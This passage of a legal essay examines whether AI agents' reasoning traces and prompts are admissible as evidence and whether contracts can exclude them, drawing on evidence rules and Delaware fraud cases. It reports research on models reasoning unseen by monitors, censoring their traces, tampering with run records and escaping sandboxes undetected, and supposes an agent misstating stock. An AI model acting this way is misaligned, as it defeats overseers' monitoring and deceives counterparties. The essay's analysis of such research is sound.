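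One of these properties is a model's need to write its reasoning down. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was problems that would take the student about six minutes. Accepting a delivery date is presumably much easier than a 40-minute competition problem, so an agent could weigh both readings of "quarter" and leave no written sign.

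AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but still struggled when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. As recently as March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented models' lack of control over their reasoning as a reassuring limitation. The AISI models were following explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often this happens in ordinary use. The buyer's lawyer therefore has a reason to ask what instructions the agent was given about its reasoning, but a supplier's trace is not suspect merely because a model could have censored it.

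OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, offers some evidence about why this is happening. It examined how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. Models reasoned better without writing as the underlying models got better at predicting text, and also with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, could increase their control over what they write, as could training on other models' text. Wang and colleagues call the two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their traces.

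The blog post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence for the link between better text prediction and unwritten reasoning. If the link holds, ordinary progress will make traces less complete, even if no company tries to hide anything. OpenAI's safety document for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, already reports that Astra's traces contain less incriminating information about the model's misbehaviour than those of earlier models.

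### A record made at the time and an answer given later

Hoffman also points out that an agent composes a new answer whenever a lawyer asks for its reasons. Testimony and admissions rest on the assumption that there is something fixed to retrieve, such as what a witness saw, and Hoffman doubts that a reasoning trace retrieves anything like that.

This is a good argument against explanations that an agent gives months later. By then the dispute has begun, the company may have switched to another version of the model, and the wording of the lawyer's question may influence the answer. Hoffman also cites research finding that models have a real but limited and unreliable ability to report their internal states. Solan's reason for distrusting Zehmer also applies, because an explanation given after a lawsuit begins is easy to shape to suit one side.

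A saved trace from 5 October differs from the model's later answers because it is a fixed text from before the dispute. It may also have influenced the sale, because the model uses earlier text as input when it produces each new piece. Hoffman is too quick to conclude that the trace has little value from the fact that later answers are unreliable. The closest human comparison is between a note a clerk wrote during a negotiation and the clerk's testimony a year later. The note may be incomplete or even misleading, but it is at least evidence of what the clerk had written down before the deal closed.

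The summaries that model providers give customers fall between the two. They date from around the time of the sale, but a second model selected what to keep.

The rules of evidence partly reflect these differences. Hearsay is, roughly, an out-of-court statement that a party offers to prove that its contents are true, and Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the statement to come from a person. Machine output is therefore often not hearsay, although ComplexDiscovery's exercises include the proposition that this is less reassuring than it sounds. For example, an agent's log can contain an employee's words, which can still be hearsay. Under Rule 803(6), courts admit routine business records despite the hearsay rule, but a judge can exclude one if the other side shows that its source or method of preparation makes it untrustworthy.

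Even provenance records need some checking. According to 凤凰网科技, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had tried to tamper with their own run records. The agents' reasoning remained transparent, and the evaluation group METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered that reasoning. In those incidents, a court would have been wrong to assume that the logs were more reliable than the reasoning traces.

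### Exclude the trace, or admit it and weigh it?

Unreliable evidence can still be admissible. Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it even slightly changes the probability of a fact that matters to the case. Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence when the danger of misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweighs its value. Courts routinely hear witnesses who have poor memories and a lot to gain, and rely on cross-examination to expose these problems.

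Reasoning traces can help a court even if they are often unfaithful. Suppose the buyer wants to prove that the ambiguity affected how the supplier's agent handled the sale, and the judge initially thinks this is as likely as not. Suppose also that an agent mentions such an influence 25% of the time, the figure from Anthropic's test, and that it mentions an ambiguity that had no effect on it only 1% of the time. A trace that mentions the ambiguity then raises the probability from 50% to about 96%, since 25 ÷ (25 + 1) ≈ 0.96. A trace that doesn't mention it lowers the probability only to about 43%.

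The result depends mostly on the second number, which is invented. If the model mentions irrelevant ambiguities 10% of the time, the probability rises only to about 71%. If it lists alternative readings in 25% of its sales whether or not they affect anything, the trace gives no evidence about influence. An expert could estimate this rate from the supplier's other orders. The expert could also run the same model on the sensor negotiation many times, with and without a calendar date in the contract, to see whether its behaviour changed. These runs would be a better guide to what drove the agent than a close reading of one trace, but they would require the original prompts and the right version of the model, and they might cost too much for a $400,000 order.

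Proving what the agent had noticed is simpler. If the trace contains both readings, the model produced both before it closed the deal, whatever drove its decision. The buyer would still have to persuade the court that this counts as the supplier's knowledge, but that is a question of law and does not depend on whether the trace is faithful.

Safety researchers face a similar choice, and most read the traces while allowing for their faults. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) calls this monitoring imperfect and possibly fragile, but recommends using it alongside other methods. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors given traces did better than those given only actions, and that longer traces were typically easier to monitor.

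AISI's tests show how much a monitor can miss when it sees only actions. In the weakest of its simulated sandboxes (closed environments meant to contain a model), Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. Although a court would be reconstructing a sale rather than trying to stop an escape, it would also be relying on actions alone if it had the tool logs but no reasoning trace.

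Supporters of exclusion can still reasonably worry that jurors will treat a trace as an admission, whatever an expert tells them about faithfulness. The worry is weaker when a judge decides the case without a jury, or when the parties use an arbitrator, as many commercial parties do. Traces may also become less informative if companies expect courts to read them. But the reliability evidence alone supports something narrower than Hoffman's sketch. It is a good reason to exclude explanations that agents give after the dispute begins, and to be sceptical when a party offers a trace to prove why an agent acted, but not to exclude a saved trace that shows what information the agent had.

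Federal courts may soon have a specific rule for machine-generated evidence. Proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers such evidence without an expert witness in cases where one would normally be needed. The party would have to meet the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient data and a reliable method applied reliably to the case. At the end of August 2026, ComplexDiscovery described the proposal as still unsettled and said the federal advisory committee on evidence was due to return to it in the autumn.

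The rule would probably matter little to a buyer who only wanted to show that the supplier's agent had received the figure of 4,000, because that buyer would not be asking the court to accept a machine's conclusion. It would matter more if the buyer offered the agent's own account of why it closed the deal. It would matter most for predictions of the kind Arbel and Hoffman propose, but those might also have the best chance of satisfying it, because researchers have measured how often they are right.

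## Can parties agree in advance to keep evidence from a court?

If a judge would otherwise admit the supplier's trace, only the clause can keep it out. On 5 October, the buyer gave up its right to use the trace, before either company knew they would disagree about a delivery date. American courts used to refuse on principle to enforce promises like this. They now presume them valid, but the decisions behind that presumption mostly concern where to sue, who decides the case, and evidence that a party agreed to let in.

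### From refusal to a presumption of validity

In *Home Insurance Co. v. Morse* (1874), an insurer had promised not to move lawsuits from state court to federal court. The US Supreme Court refused to enforce the promise. It called agreements in advance to deprive courts of their jurisdiction "illegal and void", and remarked that nobody could waive a jury trial in future disputes.

*If You (Re)Build It, They Will Come* (Noyes, 2007) traces how the courts abandoned this position. For decades they followed *Morse* and refused to enforce arbitration clauses and clauses choosing a particular court. Congress changed the rule for arbitration in 1925. In 1964 the Supreme Court held Michigan farmers to a contract term that let an equipment company sue them in New York. In 1972 it told judges to enforce a freely negotiated choice of court unless there was a strong reason not to.

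The most important case for Hoffman's clause is a criminal one, *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995). Rule 410 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally keeps a defendant's statements in plea negotiations out of the trial. When Gary Mezzanatto, who faced drug charges, wanted to negotiate, the prosecutor would talk only if he agreed that the government could use his statements to contradict him if he later testified differently. Mezzanatto agreed, the talks failed, he testified differently, and the prosecutor used the statements. The Supreme Court upheld the waiver, relying on a "background presumption" that people can waive their legal rights by voluntary agreement, including the protection of evidence rules. Noyes argues that the reasoning also applies to civil cases, since courts should, if anything, protect criminal defendants more than civil parties.

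### Mezzanatto's waiver let evidence in

In *Mezzanatto*, the Supreme Court relied on the fact that the waiver let the jury hear more evidence. A defendant who tells prosecutors one thing and jurors another has lied to at least one of them, so jurors who hear both versions should reach more accurate verdicts. The buyer's waiver withholds evidence instead, because the judge must interpret "end of quarter" without the trace.

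In a footnote that Noyes quotes, the Court added that contracts made before a lawsuit get "closer judicial scrutiny" than agreements reached during one. This makes sense in the sensor deal, because once the buyer has sued, its lawyers can estimate what the trace is worth and ask for something in return for giving it up. On 5 October there was no dispute to value, and the buyer's agent may have accepted the clause as just another of the supplier's standard terms.

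According to Noyes, the evidence waivers that courts have enforced cover objections to hearsay, document authenticity and expert qualifications, as well as claims of privilege, and all of them let evidence in. In *Whither Bespoke Procedure?*, twelve years before he sketched the clause, Hoffman (2014) looked for court decisions on contract terms about evidence and found only two groups. One involved insurance policies, which can also produce evidence by requiring a customer to answer questions under oath or give up doctor-patient confidentiality.

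The other group concerned merger clauses, which do keep evidence out. Some go beyond the usual statement that the writing is the whole agreement. Hoffman quotes a lease from a 1963 New Jersey case under which no earlier negotiations "shall be used to interpret or construe this lease". This term is close to the evidence waiver in his own sketch and arguably goes further, because it excludes what landlord and tenant told each other, while the supplier mainly wants to exclude text that the buyer never saw. A court that would enforce the lease term should therefore have little trouble enforcing the waiver.

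Contracts that require mediation before a lawsuit often make anything said in the mediation inadmissible. These terms give weaker support to the sketch because Rule 408 of the Federal Rules of Evidence already restricts the use of settlement talks, and they largely copy it.

Still, there is a good argument for extending *Mezzanatto* to the buyer's waiver. American judges mostly let the parties decide what evidence to offer. If the buyer had never asked for the trace, the judge would have known just as little about it, and nobody would think the court had acted improperly. The dispute is also a private one between two companies over $400,000 of sensors. A judge would probably enforce the waiver in version one, but *Mezzanatto* supports that result less firmly than its presumption suggests.

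That reasoning does not cover everything in the sketch. Erickson (2018), in *Bespoke Discovery*, warns against reading *Mezzanatto* too broadly. Two companies may be able to agree that neither will ask a court to dismiss a case at the outset, but that doesn't mean they can write their own test for dismissal and require the judge to apply it. The promise not to demand or introduce the trace resembles the first kind of agreement, because each side gives up a right of its own. The fallback sentence, which gives the trace "no weight" if a tribunal admits it anyway, resembles the second. So does the heading's statement that agents' reasoning is "not relevant", since relevance is a legal test that judges apply.

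### Broad freedom, few decisions

Noyes thinks parties have almost complete freedom to make such agreements. He proposes that they may change in advance any rule they could waive during a lawsuit or by choosing arbitration, unless Congress has forbidden it. The contract must also be valid under ordinary contract law, and it can't waive the rights of people who did not sign it or "irreparably discredit the courts". On this view the sensor clause is enforceable, because the buyer could decline to request the trace in March and so could promise in October not to request it.

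The law professor Robert Bone, quoted by Erickson, says treatises repeat that parties have broad power to limit discovery by contract, but that these claims "rely on flimsy case law support". Often the treatises cite one decision, *Elliott-McGowan Productions v. Republic Productions*, from a federal trial court in 1956. The contract in that case gave one company a year to inspect the other's books after receiving a statement of account. When the company asked to see them later, in a lawsuit, the court held it to the contract because the limit was reasonable in the circumstances.

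According to Hoffman, only three later decisions had cited the case by 2014, and none cited it on limiting discovery by contract. The standard treatise on federal procedure also criticises the decision. According to the treatise, such terms are likely mainly where one side has much more bargaining power, and private contracts are a poor reason to set aside rules meant to bring out the facts before trial. A 1961 *Harvard Law Review* note objected that if a contract blocks discovery but not admissibility, the facts come out at trial instead, and the court has to deal with surprises. Hoffman's sketch avoids this problem because its waiver covers both discovery and admissibility.

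Other courts have been less willing to enforce such agreements. In 1978 a federal appeals court considered an agreement that provided for documents and "no deposition", and it declined to read those words as ruling out depositions forever because that would be manifestly unjust. Erickson also cites an Indiana court that wrote in 1933 that it was "far better for the courts to make the rules of evidence", and a Kansas court that said in 2000 that parties may not devise their own. Several courts have struck down limits on discovery in arbitration agreements, including an agreement for job applicants at a steakhouse chain and one with FedEx Ground that had "virtually" eliminated discovery. The courts in those cases were protecting people with little power to negotiate, and a company buying 10,000 sensors may not be in that position.

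The federal rules do not settle the matter either. Rule 29 lets parties "stipulate" to changes in discovery procedure unless the court orders otherwise. Noyes reads this as allowing parties to have no discovery at all, if they agree to it in writing. Erickson reads the rule more carefully. She points out that lawyers usually use "stipulation" for an agreement made while a case is pending, and that neither the rule's text nor its history shows whether it covers contracts signed earlier. Even if it does, its opening words let a judge override them.

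Bone and Noyes disagree less than they seem to. Noyes accepts that few courts have ruled on contracts that change the rules of civil procedure, and Bone thinks judges seem willing to enforce most agreements about procedures they regard as suitable for advance contracting. Bone would not let parties interfere with a judge's ability to decide by principled reasoning. Erickson doubts that this restriction would invalidate many discovery terms, because a judge can reason properly from whatever facts the parties present. She expects courts to enforce ordinary limits on discovery between commercial parties. That seems the best prediction for version one, but the law is not settled enough for a supplier's lawyer to promise a client that the clause would work.

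### Could the parties have given up the right itself?

Dodge, in *The Limits of Procedural Private Ordering* (2011), proposes that parties should be free to change a procedure to the extent that they could change or waive the right on which the claim rests. If they could, a court should treat their contract as it would treat an agreement reached during the lawsuit. Dodge worries that parties will otherwise use procedure to escape rules that they can't escape directly. For example, a company that can't make its customers waive a right might instead make them waive the evidence they need to prove a violation.

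The buyer's claim in version one depends on a delivery date. The companies could have chosen any date, or agreed that the supplier owed nothing for late delivery, so under Dodge's test they may also restrict the evidence about what the date meant. The waiver has a substantive effect, because without the trace the buyer will probably have to argue that the supplier had reason to know of the buyer's reading, not that it actually knew. But parties may contract for a different way to resolve misunderstandings, so they could have accepted this loss openly.

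The result is different when the parties can't sign away the right. American sales law lets them set reasonable standards for good faith but does not let them disclaim the duty. Dodge's test would therefore not allow a clause to exclude records showing that the supplier diverted the sensors to another customer and lied about the reason. Courts also restrict advance waivers of liability for deliberate lies in a contract, which is the problem in version two.

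Hoffman's sketch fits this test well, because its evidence waiver covers only disputes about the contract's terms and has exceptions for fraud and other matters that parties can't waive. A supplier's clause that copied only the heading and declared agents' reasoning inadmissible for every purpose would be much weaker. Courts don't have to use Dodge's test, but it explains why a judge might enforce the waiver in one dispute and refuse in another.

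### Contracts rarely limit discovery

Courts have decided few cases on such terms, partly because few contracts contain them. Hoffman searched EDGAR, the database in which US public companies file their important contracts, and found only one agreement that limited discovery in a future court case. That agreement, a form contract for Mazda dealers, narrowed the issues in dispute but did not stop either side from obtaining material relevant to those issues. In a separate set of more than 1,200 credit card agreements, the only terms about discovery were a handful on inspecting evidence for related insurance products.

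Terms about evidence were only slightly more common in EDGAR. In 52 contracts, the parties waived objections to using copies instead of originals, and in 83 they declared the contract authentic. By comparison, earlier research found jury waivers in about 20% of the important contracts in the database.

Discovery terms are also uncommon in contracts with arbitration clauses. Erickson reports one study in which 2.1% of credit card agreements with arbitration clauses addressed discovery, and another in which 6% of chief executives' employment contracts did. The rate was higher, about 21%, in a sample of only 28 franchise agreements. These figures predate AI agents and include terms that expand discovery as well as terms that limit it.

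Kevin Davis and Helen Hershkoff, who had written about the dangers of such contracts, replied on the Harvard Law Review's blog that researchers were looking at the wrong sample, because a database of signed contracts doesn't show which ones end up in court. They proposed that federal plaintiffs be required to state on the cover sheet whether the parties had opted out of any procedural rule. Their criticism is fair if the aim is to measure the burden on courts, but it does less to explain why companies that complain about the cost of discovery hardly ever limit it by contract.

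These clauses may be rare partly because parties can't easily know in advance which evidence they will want. The supplier can't tell on 5 October whether its agent's trace will help or hurt it. Uncertainty about enforcement probably adds to this, since a term is worth less if a judge may ignore it. Hoffman's further explanation is that new contract terms tend to spread in bursts after a shock instead of gradually. Agents that write thousands of words about every purchase could be such a shock. If so, the old figures are a poor guide to how many companies will want an exclusion clause, though the past rarity of these clauses does explain why judges have so little law to apply to them.

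### The "notes" that did not cover AI prompts

The closest recent decision involves an agreement made during a lawsuit. The Conservation Law Foundation, an environmental group, sued Shell and other companies over a fuel terminal in New Haven, Connecticut, alleging that they had not prepared it for rising seas and stronger storms. The foundation hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert witness. Her research assistant, Alexander Kaurov, used OpenAI's GPT-4o to search the documents Shell had handed over for potentially relevant items, and Shell asked for the prompts.

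The parties had agreed by email in August 2024 that draft expert reports and certain expert communications, "including emails, notes, and other correspondence", would be exempt from discovery. According to Minerva26's *When Your Expert Uses AI* (2026), a commentary from an electronic-discovery company, the foundation argued that the prompts were notes. It also argued that they were search terms it had already disclosed and that nothing else existed.

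Magistrate Judge Thomas Farrish rejected all of this on 18 May 2026. He had ruled earlier in the same case that an agreement must be "quite clear" before a court will deny otherwise relevant discovery because of it, and it was not quite clear that a prompt is a note. Mayer Brown's *Court Orders Disclosure of Expert Witness’s AI Prompts* (2026) reports that he treated how Oreskes narrowed down the documents as part of her method, which the other side may examine. Kaurov had used the word "prompt" in a sworn declaration, so the judge doubted the claim that nothing else existed. As Greenberg Traurig's *The New Litigation Metadata* explains, the foundation had to disclose any further prompts or queries, or formally confirm after a diligent search that there were none. The order did not require it to produce every AI output.

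The foundation objected, and on 3 June District Judge Vernon Oliver suspended the order while he considered the objection. The foundation argued that the 2024 agreement expressly protected this kind of research material. It also argued that Shell had asked for the prompts only in emails and letters, never in a formal discovery request. Minerva26 thought this procedural argument was the most likely to succeed.

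On 20 November Oliver overruled every objection and affirmed the order in full, according to Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026). He also added a second ground. Federal rules require an expert's report to disclose "the basis" for her opinions, and he found that this includes the prompts used to choose her documents. The foundation has until 18 December to comply.

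The "quite clear" rule bears on the sensor deal, but the second ground doesn't, because expert witnesses have disclosure duties that a supplier's sales agent doesn't. Farrish applied the rule to an agreement between lawyers in a pending case, the kind that *Mezzanatto* treats more leniently than a contract signed before any dispute. He held only that these parties had not clearly shielded prompts, not that parties can never do so. Greenberg Traurig advises lawyers who want to limit discovery of AI materials to say so directly, but adds that a court might still not enforce the limit.

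Hoffman's sketch passes this test for the items it names, which include agent prompts and reasoning traces, but its coverage of other records is less clear. It omits the summaries that many model providers supply in place of the trace, and a judge who would not read "notes" to include prompts might not read "reasoning traces" to include another model's summary of them. It is also not quite clear that "deliberative logs" covers a stock query. Drafters can fix this by naming each kind of record, but they would have to update the list as AI companies change what they give customers.

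### Why an arbitrator may be readier to enforce the clause

Judges have a duty to the public as well as to the parties, and apply rules the parties did not write. Arbitrators work for the parties and get their powers from the contract. Erickson expects arbitrators to worry less than judges about whether unusual discovery terms undermine the institution, because arbitration has long let parties choose the procedure.

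The clause would also change less in arbitration, because discovery there is usually narrower. Under one major provider's rules, each side may take one deposition. Other rules require the arbitrator's approval before either side must produce documents. Arbitrators also tend to apply the rules of evidence loosely, and Hoffman found more than 200 contracts that dispensed with the hearsay rule in arbitration. The buyer would have to justify asking an arbitrator for the supplier's trace even without the clause, but the clause would let the arbitrator refuse by citing the buyer's own promise.

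A losing buyer would have little chance of reversing that decision. Courts don't set aside an award merely because the arbitrator misread the law. Federal law lets them set one aside if the arbitrator wrongly refused to hear evidence "pertinent and material to the controversy", so a cautious arbitrator might admit the trace to avoid a challenge. But if both parties agreed to exclude the evidence, the arbitrator has a good reason to refuse it. Some arbitration providers set minimum rights to information that contracts can't remove, mainly in consumer and employment cases.

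Noyes sees no reason for judges to be stricter than arbitrators. Courts turn arbitrators' awards into enforceable judgments, so he asks how the same procedures could be unacceptable when a judge uses them. One answer is that court decisions set precedents, which Noyes himself counts as an advantage of courts because they help other companies value and avoid disputes. A published ruling on what "end of quarter" means is less useful to other traders if the two sides agreed to hide some of the evidence. Another answer is that taxpayers fund the judge, whereas the parties pay the arbitrator. These reasons justify some extra caution by judges, though probably not a refusal to enforce the waiver in an ordinary delivery dispute.

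### Conclusive-evidence clauses in England and Singapore

The sketch also makes the signed order "conclusive evidence of the terms agreed". Such clauses are familiar in English banking law. In *Bache & Co v Banque Vernes* (1973), a French bank guaranteed a customer's debts to a London broker and agreed that the broker's notice of default would be conclusive evidence of the amount due. The Court of Appeal held that the notice bound the bank. Lord Denning thought the practice acceptable because the brokers and bankers who used such clauses were honest and unlikely to make mistakes. English courts generally allow exceptions for fraud and, under many clauses, obvious error.

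Singapore's Court of Appeal took a similar approach in *Pertamina Energy Trading v Credit Suisse* (2006). The contract made the bank's account statements conclusive unless the customer objected by a deadline. The company did not object in time, and the court enforced the clause.

There is less American authority. Outside insurance, Hoffman found no decision approving a contract term that shifts the burden of proof, but he cites a 2004 Connecticut case about terms that make a document prima facie evidence, which proves a point unless the other side rebuts it. A conclusive-evidence clause goes further by removing the chance to rebut.

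In version one of the sensor deal, the parties agree on the order's wording but dispute its meaning, so the supplier still needs the separate waiver to keep the trace out. The English and Singaporean cases would help if the parties disputed what the agreed terms were. For example, if the agents' messages mentioned a price of $38 and the signed order said $40, a conclusive-evidence clause would settle the price.

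Under English law it might not need even that. English judges disregard earlier negotiations and each side's private intentions when they interpret a contract, a rule the House of Lords reaffirmed in *Chartbrook v Persimmon Homes* (2009). The trace would therefore not be a guide to what "quarter" means, though it could become relevant if the buyer asked the court to correct a mistake in the written order or alleged that the supplier had misled it. Two companies could therefore get much of what Hoffman's waiver offers by choosing English law and an English court. But an American court might decline to apply English law to a sale of sensors with no connection to England.

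## Is a promise not to rely on outside statements enforceable?

Judges have far more experience with non-reliance clauses than with contract terms about evidence. Subsection (c) of Hoffman's sketch, the promise about agents' explanations, is a narrow version of the non-reliance clause that buyers and sellers of companies have used for decades. American courts often hold businesses to the ordinary version. Those decisions support (c) fairly well, but they give much less support for keeping an agent's private reasoning out of court, because the other side never relied on that reasoning. A supplier's lawyer might still cite them in support of the whole sketch.

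### How the promise defeats a fraud claim

Suppose again that the supplier's agent told the buyer's agent in a message that all 10,000 sensors were in the warehouse. Its stock query had returned 4,000, and the signed order does not mention stock. The buyer sues for extra-contractual fraud, which means fraud by a false statement made outside the written contract. In Delaware, whose law governs many large American business deals, the buyer would have to prove that:

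- the supplier made a false statement;
- the supplier knew it was false, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was true (lawyers call this state of mind scienter);
- the supplier wanted the buyer to act on it;
- the buyer did act on it, and was justified in relying on it;
- the buyer lost money as a result.

A non-reliance clause removes the fourth element. The supplier shows the judge the buyer's signed statement that it relied on nothing outside the contract, and the judge can dismiss the claim without a trial. The supplier doesn't have to show that the message was true or even honest. In practice, this might keep the agent's trace out of court more effectively than Hoffman's evidence waiver would, because a buyer whose claim fails at the outset never gets to use the evidence.

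A merger clause usually doesn't have this effect. It settles which promises are terms of the contract, so the buyer can agree that the message about the warehouse was never a term and still say it believed the message. The Delaware Supreme Court held in 1982 that a merger clause does not prevent a claim for fraudulent misrepresentation, and the Restatement has the same rule.

### ABRY: a $500 million sale and a $20 million cap

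In the leading case, *ABRY Partners V, L.P. v. F&W Acquisition LLC*, Vice Chancellor Leo Strine (2006) considered the sale of F&W, a magazine publisher. One private equity firm, Providence, sold it to another, ABRY, for $500 million in 2005. ABRY had offered roughly ten times the company's yearly earnings, so each extra dollar of reported earnings could add about ten dollars to the price.

After the sale, ABRY concluded that F&W's managers and Providence had inflated the earnings. It alleged, for example, that F&W sent new subscribers back issues with their first magazine to record the revenue sooner, and that F&W added a week to a British subsidiary's quarter. ABRY thought the company was worth about $400 million and wanted to return it.

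Two terms of the contract were obstacles to this. ABRY had agreed that Providence and F&W had made no representations outside the contract, and that neither would be liable for anything in data rooms or management presentations. It had also agreed that its only remedy for a misrepresentation in the contract would be an arbitration claim for at most $20 million, which was 4% of the price.

ABRY accepted that the first promise was binding and sued only over statements in the contract, including F&W's warranty that its accounts were accurate. Strine still explained why Delaware courts enforce such promises. If a buyer signs a statement that it relied on nothing outside the contract and later sues because it did, it has to prove that it lied in order to prove that the seller did. Strine called this the "Double Liar" problem. He added that judges sometimes get fraud cases wrong, especially when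 the alleged lie was spoken and nobody can be sure it happened, and that a seller who wins such a case still has to pay its lawyers.

The cap on damages was more difficult, because it applied to false statements in the contract. Strine enforced it for honest mistakes, carelessness and even recklessness, but not for deliberate lies. If ABRY could prove that Providence had lied about a fact in the contract, or knew that F&W had, ABRY could seek full damages or cancel the sale. Strine acknowledged that he was departing from the Restatement, which would also have refused to protect a reckless seller.

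In Delaware, a business can give up claims over lies told outside the contract if it does so clearly, but the other side can't use the contract to protect itself from its own deliberate lies in the contract itself. Strine insisted that the waiver be clear, so a party that has only a standard merger clause is still responsible for what it said during negotiations.

One of his reasons applies less well to AI agents. When two executives disagree about what one of them said over dinner, a court may be unable to tell who is right. But when two agents negotiate, both sides normally have a copy of every message, so there is little doubt about whether the supplier's agent claimed to have 10,000 sensors. A court might still enforce the clause because the buyer promised, but that would protect the supplier from a well-documented claim.

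### The Delaware cases of 2026

Delaware judges applied ABRY in several large disputes in 2026. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC*, Justice Abigail LeGrow (2026), writing for the state's Supreme Court in January, called ABRY "the lodestar" for contracts that limit liability for outside statements. Johnson & Johnson had bought Auris, a medical robotics startup, in 2019. It paid $3.4 billion in cash and agreed to pay more if Auris's products met certain goals, according to a summary by the law firm Potter Anderson (2026).

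One of those later payments was $100 million, due if regulators cleared an Auris device for treating lung tissue by the end of 2022. On 24 January 2019 Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, told Auris that clearance was so certain that the money was an "effective up front payment". The device depended on a Johnson & Johnson catheter. A patient in a study of that catheter had died seven weeks earlier, and the Food and Drug Administration had since opened an inspection. Johnson & Johnson's deal team had known this for ten days when Gorsky spoke, but Auris did not find out until after the sale.

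The merger agreement contained a good non-reliance clause, but it bound only Johnson & Johnson. Auris never promised not to rely on what Johnson & Johnson said. Johnson & Johnson pointed instead to a term that limited the remedies available after closing, but LeGrow held that this term could not replace a promise Auris had not made, and the fraud finding stood.

In March, David Hume, a magistrate in the Court of Chancery (Delaware's business court), considered a contract without a non-reliance clause. In *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Sphera Solutions, Inc*, Hume (2026) let the former owners of SupplyShift, which helps businesses track their suppliers' sustainability, pursue a fraud claim. They had sold the company to Sphera, partly in return for a payment that depended on the next year's revenue. They allege that Sphera promised a bigger marketing budget when it had already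 finalised a budget that set SupplyShift's target more than $1 million below the level needed for the payment. Hume had to assume the allegations were true because the case had not reached trial. The merger clause did not block the claim because the sellers had never stated that they relied only on the contract.

Delaware courts have sometimes given a merger clause more effect. In two earlier cases that Hume discusses, *Black Horse* and *Albertsons*, the clause was enough to defeat claims about promises that the parties made while negotiating but left out of the contract. In Hume's view, these were never really fraud claims, and the clause was simply keeping earlier promises out of the deal, as it usually does. *Park7* (2025) is a more recent exception. In the sensor deal, the supplier could argue that the merger clause defeats a claim over a message promising to ship by October. But a message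 about what is in the warehouse today is a statement of fact, and a merger clause alone would probably not protect the supplier from a claim over it.

The Court of Chancery then decided two fraud cases on 31 July, and the contrast between them shows how much a non-reliance clause matters.

*No Swerving from Fraud* (Grosack, 2026) describes the first, *SwervePay*. A group of private equity investors owned a debt-collection platform and wanted to add SwervePay, a small payments company. They offered about $20 million in cash and shares, plus up to $53.75 million depending on how many of the platform's existing payments SwervePay could take over. They told the sellers that the platform handled $34 billion a year, a figure from an investment bank's industry estimate. Their own analyst put it at about $5.2 billion. In emails, the investors' deal team discussed whether there was "any intellectually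 honest way" to present the larger number. They then sent it without qualification, and the next morning one of them called it "meaningless".

The sellers had not signed a non-reliance clause, so they could take their claim to trial, where those emails proved that the investors had known. Cooley's *SwervePay Obtains Fraud Judgment Awarding $120 Million* (2026), an announcement by the sellers' lawyers, puts the award at about $150 million with interest.

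In the second case, *Feeney Brothers Excavation Trust v. Artera Services Holdco, LLC*, Judge Patricia Winston (2026) dismissed the claim before trial. The Feeney brothers had sold their utility construction business for a base price of $700 million, taking $30 million of it in units of the buyer's group, Artera, at $160 each. They allege that Artera's executives told them an independent consultant had arrived at the $160 price and that the units might double or triple in value when the company went public. By May 2024, an investor was buying units at eight cents each.

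The brothers' trust had signed a statement that nobody had made any representation to it about Artera's business or value, except for a short list in the contract. The brothers argued that this wasn't a non-reliance clause because it didn't include the words "we did not rely". Winston held that Delaware law requires no "magic words". The statement has to come from the party that later complains, and the trust had made this one. She also rejected the argument that such clauses don't apply to intentional fraud, because under ABRY that exception covers only statements inside the contract.

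If the *SwervePay* sellers had signed the Feeneys' clause, they would probably have lost too, and the emails might never have come out. But a seller who signs no such clause may still lose. *Fraud* (2025), a post on the trade site DealLawyers.com, describes *Camaisa*, a case in which the seller of a business had signed no such clause and sued over spoken assurances that the business would keep its autonomy. The judge was not persuaded, partly because the contract gave the buyer wide discretion over how to run the business.

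### Where Delaware drafting still goes wrong

Although no "magic words" are required, the exact wording still matters. The Feeneys relied on *Labyrinth*, a 2024 decision in which a very similar statement had failed. The buyer there had also stated that it had investigated the company using the seller's books, staff and documents, and the court thought this could mean that it did rely on outside information. The Feeneys' trust had stated only that it had an opportunity to ask questions, which Winston found different enough. This thin distinction matters when drafting contracts for AI agents. If an order comes with a signed record of everything the buyer's agent looked up in the supplier's systems, the buyer could argue that the contract itself shows what its agent relied on.

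Delaware's judges also disagree about concealment. In *TransDigm* (2013), the court let a buyer sue over facts the seller had actively hidden, despite a non-reliance clause, because the buyer had not also agreed that the seller made no promise about the accuracy and completeness of its information. A 2015 decision reached the opposite conclusion. Winston didn't have to choose, because the Feeneys had not alleged that they asked any questions or that Artera did anything to stop them from learning the facts.

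This bears on version one of the sensor deal, because the supplier's agent kept quiet about the ambiguity. Silence alone is rarely fraud between two businesses, since neither normally has a duty to volunteer information. But LeGrow repeats an old rule that even a nod or a wink can turn silence into concealment if it is meant to mislead. If the buyer's agent had asked whether the date was a problem and the supplier's agent had reassured it without answering, the buyer would have a much better claim. An AI agent can easily ask such questions, and it would do even better to insist that the order include the answer.

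Under these rules, subsection (c) of Hoffman's sketch is well drafted. Both parties make the promise, so it avoids Johnson & Johnson's problem, and it mentions reliance explicitly. But it covers only agents' explanations, and a Delaware supplier could get much more protection by asking for the Feeneys' clause instead.

### New York, Texas and England

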